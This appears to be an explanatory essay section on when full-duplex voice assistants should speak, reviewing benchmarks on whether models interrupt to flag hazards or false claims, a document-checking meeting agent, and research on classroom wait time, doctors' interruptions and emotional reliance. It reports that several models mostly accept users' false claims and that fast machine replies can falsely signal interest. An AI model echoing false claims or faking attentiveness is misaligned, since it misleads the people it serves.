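They tested five families of open models and ran each model five times on every recording. They counted a model as starting to speak if it began an utterance of at least four words within 4 seconds of the end of the key sentence. The table shows how often the original models did so.

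| What the speaker says or does | Moshi | PersonaPlex | VoiceChat | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Direct question | 15% | 34% | 0% | 1% | 35% |
| Rhetorical question | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| Can't recall a word | 8% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| False claim | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| Imminent danger | 10% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
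| "That's all from me", then carries on | 7% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Neutral sentence, then 1.5 s of silence | 12% | 83% | 20% | 98% | 68% |

VoiceChat and MiniCPM-o hardly ever spoke while the user was talking, even when she asked them a question. Raon-SpeechChat often spoke regardless of what she said. The results from these three models therefore show little about how models respond to hazards in particular, and the useful evidence comes from Moshi and PersonaPlex. Both responded to direct questions, and PersonaPlex responded strongly to silence, but neither reacted clearly to a false claim.

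PersonaPlex spoke 16 per cent of the time after a hazard and 10 per cent of the time after a neutral sentence. The difference is about 12 trials out of 200, which could be chance. Even if there is a small effect, nobody could rely on it for a warning.

### Opportunity, permission and inclination

The models might have recognised the problem but had no chance to speak. To test this, Peng and colleagues added 1.5 seconds of silence after the key sentence. PersonaPlex then spoke after 79 per cent of false claims and 82 per cent of hazards, but also after 83 per cent of neutral sentences. Moshi spoke after 21 per cent of both false claims and hazards, against 12 per cent of neutral sentences. This was the only case in which the problem itself seemed to make a notable difference. When the researchers restored the natural pauses instead, both models talked more, but by about the same amount whatever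 the user had said. A lack of chances to speak therefore doesn't explain PersonaPlex's failure and explains little of Moshi's.

The models might also have stayed silent because no one had asked them to interrupt. In another version, the speaker first asked the model to interrupt straight away, either if she said anything wrong or if she mentioned doing something unsafe. After the request about errors, Moshi spoke after 8 per cent of false claims and 11 per cent of neutral sentences, and PersonaPlex after 10 and 9 per cent. After the request about safety, both spoke after 7 per cent of hazards and 6 per cent of neutral sentences.

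This shows that permission isn't enough to make these models speak up, but not that they failed to notice the problem. Permission wouldn't help a model that can't follow spoken instructions about timing, even if it noticed the problem. In another benchmark, Instruct-FD, models also seldom obeyed instructions to interrupt.

Finally, a false claim might make a model more inclined to speak without quite making it start. Moshi and PersonaPlex choose a text token every 80 ms, and when they have nothing to say they choose one of two kinds of filler. The probability that they will produce a word at time t is therefore

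P(word, t) = 1 − P(padding, t) − P(end of padding, t).

This probability was higher over the 2 seconds after a direct question than after a neutral sentence, by 0.13 in Moshi and 0.07 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it was slightly lower than after a neutral sentence, by 0.03 in Moshi and 0.02 in PersonaPlex, so there was no sign of a suppressed tendency to correct the speaker.

The published comparison covers false claims but not hazards, and it measures only the models' output. A model's internal state could encode that a claim is false without making the model more likely to speak. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the models fail to detect false claims or detect them but stay silent. To find out, researchers could train a small network to read the internal state, as Züfle and colleagues did to time backchannels, and test whether it can distinguish false claims from true ones.

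### What the models say when they have the floor

In a separate experiment, the user stopped after the key sentence and left 10 seconds of silence. PersonaPlex replied almost every time. Moshi replied after 41 per cent of false claims and 48 per cent of hazards. A language model then judged whether each reply dealt with the problem.

Moshi challenged false claims in only 14 per cent of its replies to them, and PersonaPlex did so in 15 per cent. They warned about hazards even less often, in 4 and 7 per cent of replies respectively. Most of the other replies continued the topic, often accepting the false claim. Both models can stay on topic when the task is simple, since 74 per cent of Moshi's replies to direct questions and 82 per cent of PersonaPlex's were relevant.

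How often a model speaks up is therefore a poor measure of how often it helps. PersonaPlex spoke up more often when the user couldn't recall a word, but when the user stopped to let it reply, it dealt with the missing word in only 36 per cent of its replies. If its replies to hazards were no better during continuous speech than after silence, it would have warned the user about roughly 1 hazard in 90 (16 per cent of 7 per cent).

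These results suggest that at least these two models did not detect the danger. A model that had detected it and stayed silent only out of politeness should have mentioned it once the user stopped. But the models may instead have learned from ordinary conversation to go along with whatever people say.

### Models retrained for better timing

Peng and colleagues also tested versions of Moshi and PersonaPlex that Ohashi and colleagues had retrained with rewards for four turn-taking behaviours. Retrained PersonaPlex spoke after 4 per cent of hazards, down from 16, and after 2 per cent of false claims, down from 7. Retrained Moshi spoke after 1 per cent of hazards, down from 10, and after 1 per cent of false claims, down from 8.

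After retraining, PersonaPlex also spoke less after neutral sentences, down from 10 to 1 per cent, so it had become quieter in general. The sensitivity measure d′, used earlier for interruptions and backchannels, separates how often a model speaks from how well it tells hazards from ordinary talk. Comparing hazards with neutral sentences gives a d′ of 0.29 for the original PersonaPlex and 0.58 for the retrained one. Retraining doesn't seem to have made it worse at telling them apart, although the second figure depends on about eight trials against two.

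The user still hears less from the model. The retraining didn't reward warnings, so the model learned to keep quiet about hazards too. It kept responding to some other cues. After direct questions it still spoke 21 per cent of the time, and when the user couldn't recall a word it spoke 19 per cent of the time, almost as often as before.

The experiment has several limits. Its synthetic voices, which have almost no pauses, don't sound like a real person talking in a bathroom and may lack the alarm or hesitation that would help a listener. A shout of "Don't mix those!" wouldn't count as speaking because it is only three words. There is no human comparison, so the results don't show how often people would have interrupted the same monologues. The experiment tested only open models, which tend to know less than the best commercial ones, and did not include GPT-Live.

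### Commercial models

Commercial models give much better answers than Moshi and PersonaPlex, but most of the commercial models tested wait too long to answer. *FLEXI* found this in September 2025 using recordings of users in emergencies. Google's Gemini never interrupted, yet its responses scored highest for recognising the emergency, at 2.19 out of 5. Moshi and Freeze-Omni interrupted 39 and 53.5 per cent of the time, respectively, but their responses scored 0.81 and 1.84. They also took over in 55 and 94 per cent of ordinary pauses, so most of their interruptions were probably bad turn-taking. *FLEXI* describes the commercial approach as polite listening, but a score of 2.19 out of 5 is weak evidence that Gemini understood what was happening.

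A year later, *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would interrupt for various reasons, such as to challenge an interviewer who brings up a candidate's pregnancy plans. (The benchmark is separate from DuplexAct, by Dong and colleagues.) To succeed, a model had to say something suitable after the problem became clear and before the user finished talking. In some trials a written profile told the model to interrupt, in some the user asked it to aloud, and in others it received no instruction.

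| System | Profile | Spoken request | No instruction | Quality of content (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2.1 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 4.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Native Audio | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 3.94 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 18.8% | 16.3% | 1.3% | 3.71 |
| Grok Voice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.63 |
| Nemotron 3 VoiceChat | 50.0% | 0% | 15.0% | 2.61 |

GPT Realtime had the best content but almost never delivered it in time. Nemotron had the best timing, but it failed every trial in which its profile required silence, so its good timing may just come from talking a lot. Permission made little difference to GPT Realtime or Grok, as with Moshi and PersonaPlex, but it clearly helped Qwen.

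GPT Realtime may not be choosing to stay silent about what it appears to notice. *EgoVoice* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Realtime interface and Google's Live interface use voice activity detection to trigger replies, so they have the same limit as other turn-based assistants. This makes them nearly silent when the user isn't talking. In *EgoVoice*'s tests with people doing physical tasks, they spoke between 0.25 and 0.94 times per session on average.

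Even when there is a gap to speak in, the commercial models usually miss it. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested models on 50 spoken scenarios in which a risk gradually becomes clear, and on 164 videos of people making mistakes in practical tasks. A reply was on time if it began between two of the speaker's utterances in the spoken scenarios, or before the person finished the mistaken action in the videos. A separate score gives the share of replies that dealt properly with the situation, regardless of timing.

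| Model | Spoken risks: on time | Spoken risks: good replies | Visible mistakes: on time | Visible mistakes: good replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 20.0% | 59.7% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 20.9% | 61.3% | 89.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 19.8% | 54.2% | 100% | 51.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 24.8% | 18.7% | 14.6% | 13.2% |

GPT-Realtime gave a timely and useful reply at about 12 per cent of the spoken moments, assuming its on-time replies were as good as its others. MiniCPM-o was on time slightly more often, but fewer than one in five of its replies were useful. These figures don't measure warnings alone, because some of the spoken moments called for an ordinary answer.

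The much better timing in the videos doesn't show that models understand sight better than speech. Before each video, the model received a standing instruction to help, and any reply in the window counted as on time, even a useless one. The 100 per cent result is also hard to reconcile with the near silence in *EgoVoice*. The two studies used different versions of the models and may also have triggered replies differently.

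According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live doesn't have to wait for a turn to end, so it could in principle interrupt the cleaner. None of these tests of unprompted speech includes GPT-Live, but outside researchers can test it because OpenAI offers the model to developers (*Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*).

*InteractionBench* (2026) gives some evidence of how GPT-Live replies when it is its turn to speak. It tested each system with 52 probes over ten long conversations. GPT-Live passed 44, PersonaPlex 15 and Moshi 7. Some probes were false accusations, which commercial systems rejected in 15 of 18 cases and open models in 2 of 17. Others were nonsense questions, which commercial systems flagged in 23 of 30 cases and open models in 4 of 30. Commercial systems are therefore much less prone than open models to go along with whatever the user says. But a model that rejects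 a false accusation when answering may still fail to warn about bleach while someone else is talking.

### Telling a model when to speak

One way to find out what is holding a model back is to supply part of the solution and see how much it improves. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FLUID*, did this with recordings of people guiding others through practical tasks, such as making coffee, while watching through a camera. For each unprompted remark by a human guide, annotators marked when the first signs of a need appeared (a), when there was enough evidence to be sure (e), and the last moment at which speaking would still help (l). A remark that a model makes at time t then scores

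s(t) = 1 − 0.7[(e − t)/(e − a)]² if a ≤ t < e,

s(t) = √cos[π(t − e)/(2(l − e))] if e ≤ t < l,

and 0 at any other time. Suppose someone reaches for the wrong jug at 0 seconds, it becomes clear at 4 seconds that she will use it, and she pours at 10. A correction at 2 seconds scores 0.83, one at 7 seconds scores 0.84, and one at 9 seconds scores 0.51. The overall score averages over every remark that was necessary, and a model that says nothing relevant gets 0 for that remark.

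Google's Gemini 3.8 Live scored 0.063 on one set of recordings and 0.020 on the other, while the human guides scored 0.92 and 0.88. The guides' scores are high partly because the annotators built the list of necessary remarks from what those same guides had said. Another competent guide might have scored lower, though surely not as low as Gemini.

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini and JoyAI, an open model, increasing amounts of help on the first set.

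| Help given to the model | Gemini 3.8 Live | JoyAI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| Told when to speak, and kept silent otherwise | 0.259 | 0.127 |
| Also told what kind of event had happened | 0.273 | 0.119 |
| Also told the specific facts | 0.354 | 0.178 |

Telling Gemini when to speak quadrupled its score, so deciding when to speak is a large part of the problem. But the cue is also a hint that something needs saying, which may help a model that hadn't noticed anything wrong, so the improvement combines the benefits of noticing and of being willing to speak. Even when told when to speak and given the facts, Gemini earned only about a third of the possible score, so it often still gave the wrong help or gave it too late.

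Making a model readier to speak can also lead it to make more unhelpful remarks. When Zhao and colleagues let the language model in their own agent decide directly whether to speak, its score for timely help rose from 0.046 to 0.119. But it made almost 15 unprompted remarks a minute, up from 1.3, and only 2 per cent of them were both correct and on time. Over 60 per cent repeated something it had already said.

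Thinking before it responds may help a model notice the problem. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) gave open audio models recordings of conversations along with the user's phone records, and had them decide whether to correct the user. Without thinking first, Qwen3-Omni intervened for 43 per cent of the statements that contradicted the records and 36 per cent of the cases that needed no correction. With thinking, those figures were 74 per cent and 6 per cent. That raises d′, a measure of how well the model distinguishes the two, from 0.19, close to guessing, to 2.18.

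This suggests that a model can miss an error because it answers too fast, even when it has the necessary information. A voice model has little time to think between 80 ms steps, so it may need a slower model in the background to check what the user is saying. But if only one remark in a thousand contained an error, a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent would mean about 83 false corrections for every right one.

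### Checking what people say against a document

Jarvis, the meeting agent that Oh and colleagues presented in October 2026, needs only the contents of its document, not general knowledge of what is true. It also separates detecting a problem from deciding to speak.

After each turn, a language model checks whether someone has misstated a fact, lacks a fact that the document supplies, or attributes something to the document that isn't in it. A simple program then applies the waiting rule described earlier, which gives the group time to fix the problem. If nobody does, the language model writes a correction, but Jarvis stays silent if the model can't cite a sentence in the document.

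In one simulated discussion, a speaker says that people may find or use an object in 150 years, and the other speaker accepts the figure. After both have repeated it, Jarvis names the page of the document and says the figure there is 200 years.

Across 180 such discussions of research papers, Jarvis nearly always kept quiet when the speakers had answered a question or corrected an error themselves. It responded to 91 per cent of unanswered questions and 77 per cent of uncorrected errors. Its comments were at least partly correct 97 per cent of the time for questions and 95 per cent for errors.

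Because each step leaves a record, the researchers could see why Jarvis had missed some errors. In some cases, it was waiting for a problem to come up again. In 64 others, the language model found nothing wrong. Oh and colleagues say that none of the misses was a failure of comprehension, but these 64 look like failures to notice the error. Of the 166 missed errors, 117 were facts from a different paper. Jarvis is worse at detecting that a claim is missing from its document than that a number has changed.

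Jarvis did somewhat worse with real people. Twenty-three participants joined 14 Zoom meetings to discuss a paper, and a member of the research team planted errors in the conversation. Jarvis acted on 52 of the 84 planted errors and 19 of the 32 that people made by accident. Excluding errors that participants fixed first, the rates were 70 and 68 per cent. The similar rates are reassuring, because a researcher might plant errors that are unusually easy to catch. Of the 164 contributions Jarvis prepared, 148 were correct, 15 were partly correct, and one was wrong but never played.

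More participants preferred the agent to raise a hand than to speak directly, and participants rated the raised hand as less intrusive. But everyone tried the speaking version first, so some of the difference may come from getting used to the agent. Raising a hand also lets the group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment. One participant said being corrected "over and over" was "a little embarrassing".

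The wait sometimes made the correction pointless. On ten occasions, somebody supplied the right fact before Jarvis could speak, nearly always while its hand was up. In some meetings, a participant read Jarvis's pending answer aloud from the screen, so a silent display may sometimes work better than speech.

Even more participants, 21 of the 23, wanted to see the page that Jarvis was citing. Average trust in its answers rose from 2.5 to 4.7 out of 5 once they could, although this version also came later in the session. Seeing the source also makes it easier to dismiss a wrong correction. But Jarvis's silence isn't a reliable sign that a statement is true, since Jarvis missed about three in ten of the errors that participants didn't fix themselves.

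As it stands, Jarvis would be poor at warning people about chlorine gas. Its only source is its document, it normally waits for a problem to come up twice, and even without hand-raising it speaks only after 2 seconds of silence. A developer could easily give it the safety label from the bleach bottle and let it act on the first mention of a danger. Oh and colleagues compared a version that acted on the first detection with one that waited for three, and the ratings showed no clear preference. But those participants were discussing research papers, where a late correction harmed no one.

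## The timing people like and the timing that helps them

Ratings like the ones Jarvis received show which timing people liked, but it takes further argument to conclude that the timing was also good for them.

The timing someone prefers just after a conversation can differ from the timing they prefer on reflection, and both can differ from the timing that leads to the best outcome. Suppose someone is practising Portuguese with a voice tutor and can't think of the word for "receipt". One tutor supplies it after half a second, while another waits three seconds, and she sometimes finds the word herself. Straight after the lesson, she might prefer the quick tutor because the conversation flowed, but a week later, after getting stuck in a shop in Porto, she might prefer the slow one. A test can measure how many words she now recalls, whichever tutor she preferred.

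### From a high rating to a benefit

Getting from "users rate this timing higher" to "this timing serves them" takes four assumptions:

1. The timing caused the higher rating.
2. Users would still prefer that timing after thinking about it and seeing its effects.
3. What they prefer on reflection is good for them.
4. What held for the people and conversations in the test also holds in everyday use.

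In OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-Live, people compared the new models with their predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness, and said which model they preferred overall. They "strongly preferred" GPT-Live.

This is good evidence that people enjoy talking to GPT-Live more. Some of that enjoyment is a benefit in itself, because losing a thought when a machine cuts in is unpleasant. Ten minutes is also long enough for people to notice an irritating habit, whereas Kyutai's retrained Moshi did best in conversations of about 30 seconds.

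But the two products differ in more than timing. GPT-Live gives smarter answers, and OpenAI remastered its voices. A listener who likes the voice may also rate its flow higher. To isolate timing, OpenAI could compare GPT-Live with a copy that waits a second longer before replying. That would also show whether people prefer a slower assistant, which a comparison with an older product can't show.

A rating at the end of a conversation also can't reflect effects that appear later, such as whether the learner remembers her Portuguese. OpenAI plans to monitor one such effect, emotional reliance, over a longer period. It has also tested whether GPT-Live completes tasks in simulated calls to a telecom company's support line, and GPT-Live did better than its predecessor. But the caller was another AI model, so the result is weak evidence of how the timing affects a flustered human customer.

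Rare events hardly affect ratings. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a danger like the bleach, and a developer collects ratings of 500 conversations. There is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one of them contains a danger (1 − 0.999^500). If exactly one does, a life-saving warning changes the better model's win rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be less than the effect of a slightly smoother "mhmm".

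Even people's considered preferences may not be good for them, because reflection doesn't help much when people lack the relevant facts. Teachers, for example, have years to think about how they talk to students, yet most settle on a pace that seems too fast.

### Three seconds of silence in the classroom

*Wait Time* (Rowe, 1986) reviews nearly two decades of research on how long teachers pause. Rowe began with recordings of science lessons, in which teachers typically waited a second or less for an answer and reacted about 0.9 seconds after a student stopped talking. In six unusual recordings, both pauses averaged three seconds or more, and students took part more and at a higher level. Rowe and her colleagues then lengthened the two pauses, separately and together, to test whether the longer pauses were the cause.

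When the pauses averaged at least three seconds, students' answers became 300 to 700 per cent longer. Students backed up more of their conclusions with evidence and asked more questions. Fewer questions got no answer or an "I don't know", which happened with as many as 30 per cent of questions at the usual pace. Changing the pause had little effect while it stayed below about 2.7 seconds. The pause after a student's answer often mattered more than the one before it, because a teacher who reacts quickly cuts off the rest of the explanation. Students explain things in bursts, and the silences between bursts often last more than five seconds.

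Rowe also tested students' confidence in their own reasoning. She gave students a piece of laboratory equipment and said "I disagree" when they found a relationship. Three quarters of the students from classes with long pauses defended their finding through three disagreements, compared with fewer than half of those who had followed the same science programme at the usual pace.

Longer pauses can raise test scores too. *Effects of extended wait time on discourse characteristics and achievement* (Tobin, 1984) studied 20 classes in Perth, Australia, over seven lessons on probability. Teachers in ten of the classes received feedback on their pauses, and their average pause rose from 1.9 to 4.4 seconds. These classes scored significantly higher on the final test than classes taught at the normal pace. *The Role of Wait Time in Higher Cognitive Level Learning* (Tobin, 1987) reviewed other studies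 and found similar gains in science when pauses averaged more than three seconds.

However, the teachers in the Perth study also changed what they said. They tended to ask for more instead of repeating a pupil's answer. The longer pause gave them time to think of these better questions, which may account for some of the gain. A voice tutor that waited three seconds and then said the same thing as before might achieve much less.

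Teachers find the longer pauses hard to keep up. In the most successful training, they spent 6 to 12 hours teaching small groups and transcribing the recordings, and 70 to 80 per cent reached pauses of three seconds. In the third or fourth week back in class, they returned to the old pace unless they had a chance to talk about the experience. Rowe thinks they were uneasy because students had begun to question and judge each other's ideas, which had been the teacher's job. Teachers surveyed in that third week might well have favoured the fast pace, but their students might not have. One boy told his mother it was the first time anybody at school had "cared about what I really thought".

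Ingram and Elliott, in *A critical analysis of the role of wait time in classroom interactions*, offer another explanation for the unease. In ordinary conversation, a silence of more than a second usually signals trouble, so teachers feel they have to repair it. Students feel the same, which may be part of why waiting works. In one recording, a student answers "ninety nine" and hears nothing for 1.7 seconds. He checks what he was supposed to do, hears nothing for another 2.5 seconds, and changes his answer to "a hundred and fifty". Someone rating that exchange for flow would mark down the silence that gave him time to correct himself.

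Ingram and Elliott don't want teachers to apply three seconds as a fixed rule. They cite a university study in which lengthening the pause from three seconds to more than six lowered attainment on harder material, and another in which some quick students got bored. Students who hear a long silence after every answer may also lose confidence. Long pauses also depend on the teacher controlling who speaks. When students are free to respond to each other, they compete for the next turn and the pauses get shorter again.

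*Teacher Wait Time*, an April 2026 conference paper on 35 primary science classes, found that longer pauses didn't predict achievement overall but did help students who started out knowing less. This doesn't contradict Rowe, because pauses in these classes already averaged five seconds, well above her threshold. It suggests that a patient tutor could help a beginner more than an advanced learner.

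A machine can leave a three-second pause without training or embarrassment, but getting the user to accept it is harder. If a voice tutor paused for two extra seconds in each of 40 exchanges, it would add 80 seconds of silence to a ten-minute lesson, and the learner might think it had stopped working. The teachers in the 2026 study usually accompanied their pauses with verbal prompts, and a tutor could likewise say "take your time". It would also need different settings from most assistants. AssemblyAI's default limit of 1.5 seconds and LiveKit's of 2.5 are both below Rowe's threshold, so either could end a student's turn when the student pauses partway through an explanation.

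### How soon doctors interrupt

Doctors' interruptions are the other well-known case of timing that supposedly harms the person trying to speak. In 1984, Beckman and Frankel reported that doctors interrupted patients' opening statements after an average of 18 seconds. Only one of the 52 interrupted patients went on to finish. Later researchers have repeated the measurement elsewhere.

| Study | Visits | Doctors | Time to first interruption |
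|---|---|---|---|
| Beckman and Frankel | 74 | Mostly trainees, at one inner-city practice | 18 s (mean) |
| Marvel and colleagues | 264 | 29 experienced family doctors, mostly in Colorado | 23 s (mean) |
| Singh Ospina and colleagues | 112 | Primary and specialist care, in Minnesota and Wisconsin | 11 s (median) |
| Plug and colleagues | 84 | 17 Dutch family doctors | 36 s (mean) |

The figures don't show a trend, partly because they measure different things. In *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999) followed Beckman and Frankel in counting any remark that steered the conversation before the patient had finished listing concerns. Suppose a patient says "I've been getting chest pains" and the doctor asks when they come. If the patient had other problems to mention, the question counts, even though the doctor may have waited for the end of the sentence and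 so not interrupted in the turn-taking sense. A voice assistant could take its turns perfectly and still steer the conversation too early every time, by answering the first thing a user brings up.

Asking patients about their concerns seems to matter more than letting them finish. In the study by Marvel and colleagues, patients raised a new problem late in the visit 35 per cent of the time if the doctor never asked about their concerns, and 15 per cent of the time if the doctor did. Patients who finished their opening statement raised one late 16 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those who didn't finish, a smaller difference that could be chance. Those two groups also mentioned about the same number of concerns. Nobody assigned doctors to ask or not to ask, so those who asked may simply have been better at talking to patients.

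In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings of 112 visits from earlier trials of tools that help doctors and patients make decisions together. Doctors asked about the patient's concerns in only 40 of the visits, and interrupted the answer in 27 of those. The patients they didn't interrupt took a median of six seconds to finish answering.

Mohammed and Yeung (2019) called this interpretation self-contradictory in a published reply, *Physicians Interrupting Patients*. They argued that if patients need six seconds and doctors interrupt after 11, at least half of the patients should already have made their point. But the six-second figure comes only from patients who weren't interrupted. If a doctor interrupted everyone still talking at ten seconds, every uninterrupted statement would be shorter than ten seconds, however much the other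 patients had left to say. Singh Ospina and colleagues cite research in which patients talked for an average of 92 seconds when doctors let them. They also suspect that many of the short statements in their own study came from patients with no concerns. The same problem weakens the claim by Marvel and colleagues that letting patients finish takes only six seconds longer.

Many interruptions also help the speaker. In *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice* (2022), Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues found 2,405 interruptions, about 29 per visit, and classed 83 per cent as cooperative. They counted only remarks that began while the other person's turn was audibly incomplete, and left out acknowledgements such as "hmhm". A doctor who breaks in to ask how long a dizzy spell lasts helps the patient tell the story, but one who changes the subject does not. Patients made more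 than half of all interruptions and a slightly larger share of the intrusive ones.

Neither Plug and colleagues nor Singh Ospina and colleagues measured whether interruptions affected patients' health or satisfaction, so the medical evidence is much weaker than the classroom evidence. It gives a health assistant a reason to ask "Anything else?" before answering, but not a reason to avoid every interruption.

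Doctors who have tried talking less disagree about whether it helps. *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction quality?* reports that some felt more in control and less rushed after training, while others thought the techniques slowed them down. One doctor learned something important about a patient, "but only after the third 'uh-huh'".

### Help that arrives at the wrong moment

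People can value an assistant's help and still dislike its timing. In *Oops, Not Now*, Li, Maram and colleagues (2026) tested PEARL, an AI helper for a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions, for 20 minutes each. PEARL wrote its advice on the screen. It offered advice after every new link the player made on the board, even if it had just given some, unless the player turned this feature off.

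Four of the ten players complained about the unrequested advice. One said that PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it". Yet two of those four were also among the four who thought PEARL's explanations usefully complemented the display. At least five players minimised PEARL or gave up on it. Average frustration was 56.5 out of 100 with PEARL and 43.2 with the display, although some of the frustration with PEARL was due to generic advice rather than bad timing.

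Li and colleagues conclude that game helpers should normally wait until a player asks. That may be right, but their evidence shows what players disliked, not what helped them learn. Because the players took their only knowledge test after using both tools, their average score of 5.5 out of 8 can't show which tool taught them more, or whether PEARL would have taught them more by keeping quiet.

The complaints also don't show that players would reject all unrequested help. One player who liked PEARL overall objected that it gave feedback "even though you haven't finished your updates". Waiting until the player had finished an attempt would have avoided that complaint. Most players looked for help only after failing repeatedly, so a helper that offered a hint after the second or third failure might have annoyed far fewer of them. A helper that never speaks first does little for people who don't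 ask. One of the four players who complained about interruptions also avoided the tools until time ran short, and described this reluctance to ask for help as part of their personality.

Another player wanted fuller answers but thought "small hints are better" for learning. A developer wouldn't know which of these views a satisfaction score reflected.

A spoken version of PEARL would probably have annoyed people more, since a voice is harder to ignore than a message on the screen.

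### When the user's dislike is right

Users' complaints about slow or intrusive timing often matter, even if a developer who has read Rowe thinks the timing is good for them. A bad rating can reveal a harm that the developer's chosen outcome leaves out, such as lost concentration or pleasure. Two PEARL players felt that unrequested help spoiled the fun. Even if the hints had raised their test scores, people playing for enjoyment would have been right to object, because the point of a puzzle is to solve it.

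The user also has to want the outcome. A cook who asks mid-recipe how many grams are in an ounce doesn't need three seconds to work it out herself. The same pause could help a student preparing for an exam. An assistant that treated the cook as a student would be paternalistic, because it would replace her goal with a different one.

If a user dislikes an assistant's timing and nobody has measured a benefit, her dislike is the best evidence available. The teachers disliked a pause that helped their students, but their discomfort counted for less because the pauses were for the students' benefit, and Rowe had measured what the students gained. An assistant's user is usually both the person who feels the discomfort and the person who is supposed to benefit, so a company usually can't justify timing that its users dislike just by pointing to those teachers.

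So a developer who keeps timing that users dislike should be able to show that it improves something those users have said they want, by enough to make up for the annoyance. Tobin's results might meet that standard for pupils who want to do well on a test. PEARL's stream of advice doesn't meet it, because Li and colleagues have no evidence that it improved anyone's learning. Emergency warnings don't need this kind of evidence, because their benefit is obvious and a trial that exposed some users to chlorine would be unethical.

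### Asking later, measuring results and asking in advance

Asking people again later can reveal more than an immediate rating. The Portuguese learner could rate her tutor after the lesson and again a week later, when she has tried to use what she learned. The delay helps only if she has found out something in the meantime. She won't remember individual pauses, and she may not know that a different tutor would have taught her more. It would be better to show her, for instance, that she recalled 14 of 20 words after lessons with long pauses and 9 of 20 after lessons with short ones, and then ask which kind she wants next. People who gave up on the tutor may not reply, so the later ratings could look better than they should.

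Measuring the outcome directly avoids relying on the learner's memory. A voice tutor is well suited to this because software can control a pause far more precisely than a teacher can. It could randomly assign half of her vocabulary to short pauses and half to long ones, then test her on all of it a week later. Each learner would be compared with herself, so differences in talent would matter less. But tests cover only what someone thought to test, so they could miss that a learner who remembered more words had come to dread the lessons.

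The made-up figures below show why developers can't safely skip the test, even if they find that higher ratings generally go with better results.

| Learner and pause | Rating out of 5 | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Less keen, short pause | 3.5 | 50 |
| Less keen, long pause | 3.0 | 60 |
| Keen, short pause | 4.5 | 70 |
| Keen, long pause | 4.0 | 80 |

Ratings and scores have a correlation of 0.6 across the four rows because keen learners both enjoy the lessons more and learn more. But for each kind of learner, the long pause lowers the rating by half a point and raises the score by ten, so a developer who chose the timing with the higher rating would choose the one that teaches less. To find out whether ratings can stand in for results, a developer has to vary the timing and check whether ratings and results move in the same direction.

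Asking users in advance is the best protection against paternalism, because it lets them choose the goal. At the start of a lesson, a learner could tell the tutor to let her struggle for a few seconds before helping. If she later finds a pause annoying, the tutor is still doing what she asked, and she can change her mind. But she has to know the choice exists. PEARL had a control for turning off unrequested advice, but at least half the players still minimised or abandoned the tool.

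People also can't foresee everything they will want. One PEARL player said they would need a full explanation when far from a solution but only a hint when close, and no single setting would cover both. After a user's attempt has failed, an assistant could ask, "A hint, or the whole answer?" The question takes about two seconds, and the user can still say "neither".

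## Human-like timing and emotional reliance

Timing also affects how people feel about whoever they are talking to. A quick reply can suggest interest, and a well-placed "mhmm" can make someone feel heard. Full-duplex assistants can now produce both. This makes them more pleasant to use, but it might also encourage emotional reliance, which means depending on an AI system for emotional support or company to a degree that may harm the user.

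### Fast replies and feeling connected

Emma Templeton and colleagues (2022), at Dartmouth College, filmed 66 people who each had ten conversations with different strangers, on any subject they liked. The participants then watched the videos and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. They felt more connected in conversations with faster replies. When they came back with close friends, they enjoyed the conversations more overall, and faster replies again coincided with moments of greater connection.

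Quick replies may result from connection rather than cause it, since people who get on well may find it easier to predict each other's sentences. Templeton and colleagues therefore played outside listeners recordings with the gaps shortened, lengthened or unchanged. Listeners thought the speakers were more connected when the gaps were shorter. The words and voices were identical, so timing alone can change how close two people sound. It is less certain that timing changes how close the speakers feel, because nobody altered the gaps in a live conversation.

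In a conversation, the other person's speed seems to matter more than one's own. According to Chicago Booth's *Conversation bubbles as puzzle pieces*, people take a partner's quick replies as a sign of interest and attention. When the partner is an assistant, the developer controls how quickly it replies.

Even between people, speed is a weak sign of good listening. In *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, people who listened better replied faster, but the standardised coefficient was only −0.14, where 0 means no relationship. For people who did more to validate what their partner said, it was −0.22. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* shows that the meaning of a slow reply also depends on the relationship. If the same holds for machines, someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for a year may be comfortable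 with silences that would bother a new user.

### When a machine replies that fast

In a summary reprinted by MindBlog's *How fast people respond to each other* (2022), Templeton and colleagues call very fast replies an "honest signal" because people can't consciously control response times under 250 ms. Anyone who replies that quickly must also have been listening and predicting before the other speaker finished, which a bored listener would find hard to fake.

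A machine's response speed depends on its model, network connection and developer's settings. In the TACT benchmark, Moshi answered quickly whatever the speaker was doing, so a quick reply from it is almost no evidence of how it interpreted the question.

Fast replies can mislead users into thinking a machine is interested in them. Suppose, for illustration, that a person replies within 250 ms half the time when interested and a fifth of the time when not. If you initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the person is interested, one fast reply should raise your estimate to 71 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2)). If a machine replies that quickly 95 per cent of the time in either case, a fast reply should not change your estimate. A user who interprets the machine's timing as she would a person's will raise hers anyway.

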